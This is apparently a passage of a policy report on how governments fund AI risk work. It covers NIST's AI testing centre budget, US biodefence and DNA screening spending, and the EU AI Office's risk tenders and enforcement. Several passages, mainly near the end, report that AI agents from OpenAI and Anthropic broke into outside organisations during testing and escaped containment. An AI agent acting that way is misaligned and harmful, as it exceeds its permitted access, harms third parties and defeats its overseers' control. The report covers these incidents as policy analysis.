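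NIST divides the increase by activity instead of by threat. It would spend $11 million on rapid testing of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", a purpose that matches none of the four threats in the first section.

The staffing plan gives a better idea of NIST's priorities. It includes 34 new posts, among them five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. No job title mentions biology or chemistry, though the two "physical scientists" could be chemists and some of the AI scientists could be trained in biology. This suggests that NIST would spend more on the cyber threat than on the biological one.

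Most of the new specialists would earn between $144,000 and $169,000 a year. NIST expects recruitment to leave a quarter of the posts' working time unfilled in the first year, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Their pay and benefits come to $5.1 million, about a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, utilities and equipment.

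This costing is more detailed than what Anthropic has published for its biological safeguards. But NIST justifies the increase by citing "rapidly expanding demands" on the centre, and does not estimate how likely an attack is or how much harm the tests might prevent.

NIST promises that with the increase, the centre will publish eight reports on leading AI models in 2027 instead of four, and that by 2029 it will publish twelve instead of five.

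### A bigger centre in a smaller agency

The request would cut NIST's budget by 54%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut, $663 million, is money for one-off projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget. Excluding those projects, the budget would fall by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million.

More than half of that remaining cut, $175 million, comes from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers. Research and measurement would lose $115 million and buildings $40 million. AI is the only programme in NIST's request that would grow by more than inflation. The White House therefore chose to favour AI, since it could have cut the centre's budget too or kept it at $11 million.

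Some of the cuts would fall on expertise that the centre might need. Compared with a baseline adjusted for inflation, biotechnology would lose 35% of its funding and quantum research 32%. Cybersecurity and privacy work at NIST, which issued the post-quantum encryption standards that Anthropic and OpenAI are now hurrying to adopt, would lose 5%. NIST plans to keep its existing biotechnology and quantum posts and cut contracts, grants and supplies, so the centre could still ask a NIST biologist for advice, but the biologist would have less money for experiments.

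A government worried mainly about AI-assisted pathogens would have had reason to protect the biotechnology programme too, although much of that programme's work is for drug manufacturers. Competition with China explains the pattern better. Under that explanation, AI gets more money because the administration sees it as the most important contest, and testing for weapons is one of several ways the centre helps to win it.

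### Congress has not settled the amount

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NIST $1,300 million, or $1,025 million without the members' projects, and keep the manufacturing programme. But it would provide $725 million for research and measurement outside those projects, according to the committee's Democrats. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the White House requested. Any increase for the centre would have to come out of this smaller amount.

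The Senate moved more slowly. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), which was still a draft for the committee to amend and vote on. The committee called the release a step towards completing the 2027 appropriations (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

The Senate version would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which has no separate figure for the centre. In the introduction to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research as a way to make the country more competitive, much as NIST did.

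Over the summer, AI agents broke into real organisations. Six weeks into the new fiscal year, the Senate bill was still in draft, so the centre depended on stopgap funding, probably still at a rate of $10 million or $11 million a year.

A separate House bill would write the centre into law under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the White House had already requested for 2027.

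The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet say "exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody knew how many it needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but did not want to endanger the bill.

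NIST's targets give a rough cost per report. If the centre produced eight reports with $27 million, each would cost about $3.4 million. At that rate, $20 million would pay for about six reports, and $100 million would pay for about 30 a year, enough to test four new models a year from each of seven developers. The estimate is crude because the centre also does work that doesn't end in a report, and because NIST expects the cost per report to fall. But it suggests that $100 million is a plausible price for routine testing of every leading lab's models.

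Various groups support a larger budget for the centre, but they have not agreed on an amount. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, urged House appropriators to exceed the 2026 figures but named no sum. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also asks Congress to authorize the centre and increase its funding in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, wants more money for it too.

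So far the centre's budget fits Wildavsky's incrementalism. Its initial budget was $10 million, and Congress capped it at $10 million for fiscal 2026, even though the president had changed and the models to be tested were much more capable. When there is no agreed estimate of what the work costs, the previous year's amount is the easiest to defend.

### More duties and fewer public results

The AI Action Plan gave the centre several large jobs, which according to IFP include bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring the field continuously, and sharing findings to influence international standards.

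On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, noted that it gave instructions to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA, so responsibility for AI security now extends well beyond the centre. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre was reportedly going to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for AI models the White House was pursuing. In September, Trump asked the labs for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, his administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance.

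The centre has few people for this work. NIST had 93 AI posts in its 2026 budget, but it splits its AI work between the centre and a larger computing laboratory. Each person costs about $203,000 with benefits in the 2027 request, so $11 million would pay for 54 people if the centre bought nothing else. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

More money would not immediately solve this. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI and committed only $38 million of it to salaries, contracts and other costs. It had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and an agency can often use money the year after if it doesn't commit it. Still, if the centre's budget doubled, it might take a year or two to spend the money well, because NIST has many unfilled posts.

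Changes of leadership probably made recruitment harder. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the centre's acting director, and it still had no permanent director in November.

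The centre also stopped publishing its test results. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). A few days later, he argued that publication helped the United States keep its lead in AI (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing.

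This undermines NIST's case for the extra money, because NIST had asked Congress to judge the $16 million by the number of published reports. If the centre keeps its reports secret, Congress will need another way to check what the money paid for, such as classified briefings.

Secret tests can still be valuable, since a confidential warning might persuade a lab to delay a model or an agency to repair its systems. Secrecy can also keep useful details from attackers. But publishing a result lets many others act on it, including hospitals, banks and foreign governments. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public and sets safety standards.

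### Would closeness to the White House bring more money?

In autumn 2026, the White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

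Some evidence supports the second view. The White House had already exempted the centre from its cuts at NIST, and it requested more money for the centre than the House bill would authorize. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Baumgartner and Jones would also expect a budget to jump when an issue moves to more powerful people, and the White House is much more powerful than NIST's budget office.

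But the White House can only request the money, and its officials disagree about AI. Transformer reports that the Treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access to Anthropic's models, while an economic adviser pushed for terms the industry would prefer. If the centre's budget depended on one faction, it could lose the money when that faction lost influence. Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would offer some protection from this and help it attract staff, even with the small increase in Obernolte's bill.

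Political support could also affect the tests. A centre that relied on the president's staff for funding would have a reason to avoid findings they didn't want to hear. Outsiders are unlikely to notice this while the centre's reports stay secret.

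## Biological threats in the US federal budget

The federal centre that tests AI models gets about $10 million a year, while the agencies that would respond to an outbreak get hundreds of times as much. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that pays for emergency vaccines and runs the national stockpile, received $3.7 billion for fiscal 2026. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, put the combined 2024 funding of the main federal biodefence bodies at more than $20 billion, although much of that goes to ordinary research and public health. If warnings about AI and biological weapons had influenced 1% of that total, the amount would be about twenty times the testing centre's budget.

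### What the White House asked for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity". Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* lists its recommendations, one of which is that the government require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check both the order and the customer, and enforce this requirement. Despite the heading, this is a condition on grants, which the White House could impose without asking Congress for money.

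The White House's memo on research priorities for fiscal 2027 also includes DNA screening, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). Agencies are supposed to follow such memos when they draft their budget requests.

In July 2026 the White House restricted research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the restriction covers laboratory work to create or modify such a pathogen from a computer-generated design. Writing the design software is still allowed, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. Jay Bhattacharya, who runs the National Institutes of Health, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy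 calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In November the White House issued the DNA screening rule that the AI Action Plan had recommended.

Both policies leave most of the work to people outside the government. The screening policy is the better one to trace to a budget line because it also assigns new tasks to a federal agency.

### How screening works

Biologists routinely order DNA online. They send a supplier the genetic sequence they want, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published sequence could try to buy the pieces the same way.

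A supplier that screens its orders first checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason to buy. Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, an employee decides whether it is innocent. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. If the customer can't explain the order, the supplier refuses it and reports it.

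Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on AI companies, because a novice who gets past a chatbot's filters, or uses a model that has none, may still need a supplier to get the DNA. But comparing orders with a list works best for known pathogens. The Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that current tools might miss new sequences designed with AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* therefore recommends software that predicts what a sequence would do, even if it resembles nothing on the list.

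### From advice to a rule

Concern about synthetic DNA long predates chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies began developing screening software a few years later, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued its first guidance in 2010.

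Concern about AI helped turn the advice into a condition of federal funding. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening requirement for federally funded biology, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the requirement in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which explicitly states that it "helps manage the risks of AI".

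In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The old framework was due to adopt a broader definition of dangerous sequences in October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but the new policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

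The new policy is stricter than the 2024 framework it replaced, under which suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must now buy from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that NIST has verified. The rule also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

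The policy still leaves several ways around it. Privately funded laboratories can buy from anyone, and owners of older benchtop machines can keep using them. Someone could also spread an order across several suppliers, as Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, pointed out (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*). He nonetheless welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder.

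Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Congressional Research Service lists AI companies among the supporters. Support is easy for AI companies because the federal policy puts the duty to comply on DNA suppliers and their customers.

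### Who pays for screening

Suppliers pay for the software, the customer checks, the staff who review flagged orders, and at least eight years of record-keeping. They will probably pass some of this cost on to customers. As a made-up example, if screening adds $4 to an order, a federally funded laboratory that places 500 orders a year would pay $2,000 more from its research grant. Across 10,000 such laboratories, taxpayers would spend $20 million a year on screening. Like any real screening cost paid from grants, this would be hidden in the accounts as spending on research, such as work on cancer or crops.

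Universities also pay for compliance, and Esvelt expects the rule to add greatly to their biosafety officers' workload. A violation can immediately end a researcher's funding and bar them from federal money for up to five years, and it can count against the whole institution. The threat of losing grants lets the government enforce much of the rule without a large inspectorate.

A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening because, as with the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model, most of the benefit would go to other people. Major American suppliers have endorsed a screening rule for the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

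NIST has the most expensive federal job. It must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screening software, and red-team suppliers. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and that its funding was uncertain.

NIST's 2027 request was drafted months before the policy, but the White House had already named screening as a research priority for that year. Even so, the request would cut NIST's biotechnology programme by about a third after inflation. NIST could pay for screening from another programme, and its AI testing centre also plans work on biological threats. But NIST has good reason to start slowly, because it has been told to do the work when money is available and its budget is supposed to shrink that year.

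### Vaccines, stockpiles and hospitals

If someone made and released a pathogen, the response would depend mainly on ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks disease. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) gives the agency's main budget lines for three years. "Medical countermeasures" are vaccines, drugs and tests that protect people from an attack or outbreak. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) develops them, and Project BioShield buys them.

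| ASPR budget line, $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure development (BARDA) | 909 | 944 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 918 | 938 | 938 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 2 | 2 | 327 |
| Health care readiness and recovery | 305 | 307 | 30 |
| All of ASPR, including smaller lines | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

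(These figures move most staff costs into a separate line. With staff included, BARDA's appropriation was $1,015 million in 2025 and $1,050 million in 2026.)

Presidents' requests for ASPR have varied much more than its appropriations, as Wildavsky's theory predicts. The Biden administration asked for $3,768 million for 2025, and the Trump administration asked for $2,826 million for 2026. Congress provided $3,628 million for 2025 and $3,693 million for 2026, a rise of 1.8%.

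Biodefence got no obvious special treatment from Congress in the 2026 budget. Congress gave ASPR 31% more than the White House requested, but annual appropriations across the departments of labor, health and education were also 29.9% higher than the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

The CDC's total funding hardly changed either, going from $9.166 billion in 2025 to $9.148 billion in 2026, according to ASPPH, which represents schools of public health. The White House had asked for only $4.321 billion for 2026. Much of the CDC's money has nothing to do with outbreaks, so the total is a poor guide to spending on disease surveillance. KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services* reports that funding for the CDC's global health programmes, which include work on outbreaks abroad, also stayed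 flat at $693 million.

The White House has again proposed cuts for 2027. It would reduce BARDA's development funding by 31% and end the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) notes that related work would move to a CDC program. Congress refused to end the hospital program in 2026 and could refuse again.

ASPR's "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line would rise from $2 million to $327 million. The new money is for a reserve of drug ingredients, which ASPR says is needed to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The reserve could be valuable in a pandemic that disrupted trade, but it wouldn't help anyone detect a new pathogen or design a vaccine against it. Excluding this line, ASPR's budget would fall by 18%.

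The health agencies estimate that they need far more than the White House requested. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare for emergencies* gives a figure of $13.7 billion for BARDA in 2027, compared with $1.8 billion in 2026. The $1.8 billion matches the combined total for BARDA's development line and Project BioShield, for which the White House requested $1.4 billion. The agencies' estimate is therefore about ten times the request. Agencies have an incentive to overestimate their own needs, but even half of that figure would be about five times the request.

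### The cancelled mRNA projects

In August 2025, two weeks after the White House published the AI Action Plan, the health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and said the department would favour other types of vaccine.

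An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a pathogen. Developers can quickly adapt it to a new pathogen by changing the instructions, which is why mRNA vaccines were among the first available against Covid-19. This speed would be especially useful against a previously unknown pathogen, including one designed with AI. An official worried mainly about that threat would have wanted strong evidence that the alternatives were as fast before cancelling the projects.

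The cancelled projects were worth about half of BARDA's annual appropriation, although vaccine contracts usually run for several years. The appropriation still rose by $35 million in 2026, so someone who looked only at the yearly totals would conclude that work on countermeasures had grown slightly.

### Where AI appears in the budget

ASPR's budget request describes using AI to find drugs that could treat chemical injuries, radiation exposure and viral infections, and to identify people who would be at risk in a disaster. ASPR does not mention AI as a source of danger in the overview or in the plans for BARDA, Project BioShield and pandemic influenza.

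The budget does have a threat model. The Department of Homeland Security has identified 17 "material threats", including chemical, biological and radiological agents, and ASPR says that BARDA and Project BioShield work on countermeasures to all of them. Few AI safeguards link a named threat so directly to a purchase. But the list is organised by agent, whereas AI mostly changes who can make an agent and how easily. If AI made a listed pathogen easier to produce, the list would stay the same and the same vaccine would work, but a new pathogen designed with AI's help would not be on the list.

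The budget line closest to that second danger was $10 million for "Disease X", health officials' name for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic. The White House would cut it to zero. The research might continue under another heading, because BARDA would still work on treatments and vaccine technologies adaptable to many threats. ASPR gives no separate amount for that work, so it is impossible to tell whether the total effort against unknown pathogens would rise or fall.

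### Do the totals matter, or the measures?

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, regards screening as only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other preparation for pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. A hospital needs the same beds and protective equipment however an outbreak started, so on this view a budget should be judged by whether its total grows with the danger, not by whether it mentions AI.

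Suppose a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 ($16 trillion) has a 1% chance of happening each year, and preparedness programmes would prevent a twentieth of the damage. The programmes would be worth $8 billion a year. If AI raised the chance to 1.5%, they would be worth $12 billion. The best amount to spend would normally rise too, though not necessarily by half. ASPR's appropriation for 2026 grew by $65 million, and the White House has since proposed to cut it.

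If Gronvall's view is right, threat scenarios fail to influence spending because of the second step, the estimate of risk. ASPR's budget request lists dangerous agents but doesn't estimate how much AI adds to the chance of an attack, so a more alarming result from a model test has no obvious way to change the amount requested. One Senate bill would at least require the next biodefence threat assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology. But a better estimate might not be enough, because the agencies have already worked out what they think they need and the White House asked for about a tenth of it.

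Others argue that AI calls for particular measures. If AI gives many more people the knowledge to attempt an attack, controlling the materials, as DNA screening does, becomes more important. If AI makes unfamiliar pathogens more likely, health agencies need tests that don't have to be designed for a specific pathogen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) contends that the present system can't detect or respond to certain kinds of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on AI and biology, treats screening and detection separately from hospital readiness and discusses how to finance a national monitoring system.

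On this second view, a large total could give false reassurance. A bigger reserve of drug ingredients counts as biodefence, and cancelling a vaccine programme may not reduce the next appropriation. BARDA has begun a project on tests that read all the genetic material in a sample, which is one of the measures that would follow from an AI threat model, but ASPR doesn't state the project's cost.

Screening got further along the path from threat model to budget. The US government had a scenario, cited AI in 2024, chose a safeguard and eventually made it compulsory. But the costing and the budget line were missing, because the White House gave NIST the work without specifying money to pay for it. Britain, by contrast, announced £100 million for its AI Biosecurity Lab before the lab had settled its detailed programme.

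The second view fits the evidence on screening better, while the first better fits the evidence on hospitals and most vaccines. AI warnings changed the rules for buying DNA, but there is little sign that they changed what the government spends on an outbreak. Paying for the federal part of screening would not require a large shift in either budget. At the $203,000 per person in NIST's 2027 request, a team of 30 would cost about $6 million a year, less than 0.2% of what ASPR receives. Congress could easily fund that, but the amount is so small that leaving it out would not noticeably change the budget totals.

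## The European Union: contracts divided by risk and a duty to fund risk work

The European Union has linked AI threats to resources more explicitly than the American screening rule did. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, offered contracts for work on named AI risks and put a value on each. That July it also published a Code of Practice, in which AI companies promise "appropriate" resources to the people who manage such risks.

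Both come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

### A price for each risk

The AI Office wanted contractors to help it judge how dangerous these models are, and it divided the work into six lots so that different organisations could bid for each. The amounts below are estimates the Commission published before bidding, so they may differ from what it later awarded or spent.

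| Lot | Estimated value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.80 million | 19.8% |
| 2. Cyber attack | €2.00 million | 22.0% |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.80 million | 19.8% |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13.2% |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.20 million | 13.2% |
| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 11.9% |

The lots add up to €9.08 million, which matches the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A Romanian listing, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (July 2025), gives €9.33 million. The newsletter described the tender as still to come, so the Commission may have added €250,000 before bidding opened. Even if all of that went to one lot, its share of the total would rise by less than 2.5 percentage points.

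Sociotechnical risks include social disruption and the erosion of democratic processes, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Concentration of power has no separate lot, though it could partly fall under sociotechnical risks. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets out the legal basis and the tasks but gives no reason for the amounts, beyond noting that the scope of the tasks varies by lot. The cyber lot might be the largest because practice networks are expensive to build, or because officials thought the cyber threat was the most urgent. They seem unlikely to have divided the money by expected harm, because the largest of the five risk lots is worth only two-thirds more than the smallest, and estimates of harm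 from such different threats would rarely be so close.

The Commission also couldn't have based the amounts on the contractors' risk estimates, because the contracts pay for those estimates. For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to write a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They then build tests that only the Commission can use, and do red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

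This order makes sense for a regulator with few specialists, which has to buy expertise before it can rank threats. But it means the Commission divides the money before the threats are ranked. If the workshops found biological attack to be ten times as dangerous as manipulation, the weapons lot would still be worth only one and a half times as much as the manipulation lot, unless the Commission moved money or held another tender.

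### Who won, and what the money buys

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the group that won the weapons lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio and the risk-modelling organisation SaferAI, and there are three subcontractors, including GovAI. The work lasts three years. SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the American testing centre.

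The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford among the company's collaborators. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

The winners of the other lots are harder to trace. FAR.AI is a subcontractor for the manipulation lot, but its announcement doesn't name the lead contractor.

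Both winners announced their contracts in February 2026 and described the work they planned, so the announcements don't show whether they delivered it. Outsiders may never see the main products, the tests, because these are supposed to stay private. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass, but it also keeps the public from judging whether the tests were worth the money.

The sums are small for what the Commission wants. The weapons lot comes to €600,000 a year over three years. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, that pays for four people, shared among six organisations and covering four kinds of weapon. The whole tender would pay for about 20. An uplift study with volunteers in a real laboratory could use up much of the weapons lot's annual budget.

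The tender meets the conditions for influence better than most of the spending in earlier sections. Drafts of the Code had already singled out the same risks, the notice names them, and the Commission gave each one its own contract. The AI Act would have required the AI Office to buy some technical help anyway. But without a list of threats, it could have hired one general consultancy, and a specialist biosecurity group such as SecureBio might not have been involved. The threat models therefore seem to have shaped what the Commission bought, but the amounts remain unexplained.

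### The Code's promise of resources

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which other companies have to show by other means. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk.

In the safety chapter, signatories agree to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. The tender's first four lots cover these same risks and make up 75% of its value. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code suggests they consider concentration of power, among other examples.

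In the eighth of the chapter's ten commitments, signatories promise to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risks and to give those people appropriate resources. The Code lists these resources as staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

By August 2025 the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise of resources. Meta refused to sign the Code, although its own framework contains a similar promise of "sufficient" resources.

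"Appropriate" is as vague as "sufficient". The Code sets no minimum share of staff or compute and does not require a company to divide its resources among the four risks. A lab that gave 1% of its compute to safety research and one that gave 10% could both argue that their share was appropriate. Any fixed percentage would raise the definition problems described earlier and would suit some labs much better than others. But without one, someone has to ask each lab what it provides and judge whether that is appropriate.

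### How the Commission could check

The Commission gained the power to do this on 2 August 2026. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the relevant articles of the Act. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order a company to correct a problem (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

Article 91 is the most useful for checking resources, since testing a model doesn't reveal how many people worked on its safety. The Commission could ask each signatory who is responsible for each of the four risks, how many staff and chips those people had over the past year, and which of their requests managers refused. If a lab replied that it had 30 people working on the risk of cyber attack and three on loss of control, but its own framework treated loss of control as the graver danger, the Commission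 would have grounds to ask why.

This would fill a gap, because none of the labs' published figures divide safety work by threat. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading replies.

Staff could also help, because the Commission has opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI companies can report possible violations. When managers at OpenAI kept turning down the Superalignment team's requests for compute, its researchers could only tell a journalist. A similar team could now complain to a regulator, although it would have to argue that its compute was inappropriately low rather than point to a broken promise of 20%.

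The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

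Article 55 also limits how far the Commission can enforce the resource clause, because it contains no separate duty to fund risk work. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not simply for breaking a promise in the Code. A lab that spent little but still assessed its models properly would probably be safe from a fine. The clause is easier to enforce after something has gone wrong. If a lab missed a danger because it had too few testers, the Commission could fine it for the poor assessment and use the staffing figures as evidence.

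Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a lab with turnover of $40 billion. If the lab saw a 5% chance of a fine that large, its expected loss would be $60 million, and under Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit it could justify spending up to about $22 million to avoid the fine. This would give the lab a financial reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect outsiders. A lab that doubted the regulator's ability to investigate would assume a lower chance of a fine and could justify spending less.

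### About forty people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. The two counts may differ only because they were made on different dates.

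Fewer than a third of the AI Office's staff work on the risks covered by the tender. The rest do other work, such as applying other parts of the Act and supporting European AI companies. Britain's AISI has more technical staff but cannot impose fines.

The AI Office has been trying to grow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 it planned to hire another 53 people, but these posts were for enforcing the Act centrally and running a scheme for companies to test AI under supervision. In a job notice, the EU AI Office (2026) invited applications for contract posts until 8 September 2026, five weeks after the enforcement powers began.

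Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. At €150,000 each, 160 people would cost €24 million a year, compared with €5.4 million for 36. The report predicts that a team of 36 will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce a lab's promise of appropriate resources, since outsiders rarely know enough about the lab's staffing to complain.

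The budget is harder to establish than the staff numbers. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. That is less than half of AISI's start-up pledge, but it covers the whole AI Office, not just its work on systemic risk. Money may not be the only obstacle. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, and AISI's chair credited its success partly to its freedom from ordinary civil service procedures.

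### The planned investigations

The Commission's first big test involves OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents that broke into other organisations during testing. It asked both companies for information in October 2026. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

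It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have challenged the Commission's reach on these grounds, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc's report describes a possible way around the exemption, which is to treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

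Whether the exemption applies affects how far the Commission can enforce the resource clause. Underfunded containment, as in OpenAI's hacking test, is the kind of imbalance the clause should cover. If the exemption applies, the Commission could still ask about the people who manage risks from OpenAI's products, but would have much less power over the laboratories where the agents escaped. If it doesn't, the Commission could order improvements under Article 93, forcing a lab to spend money on containment.

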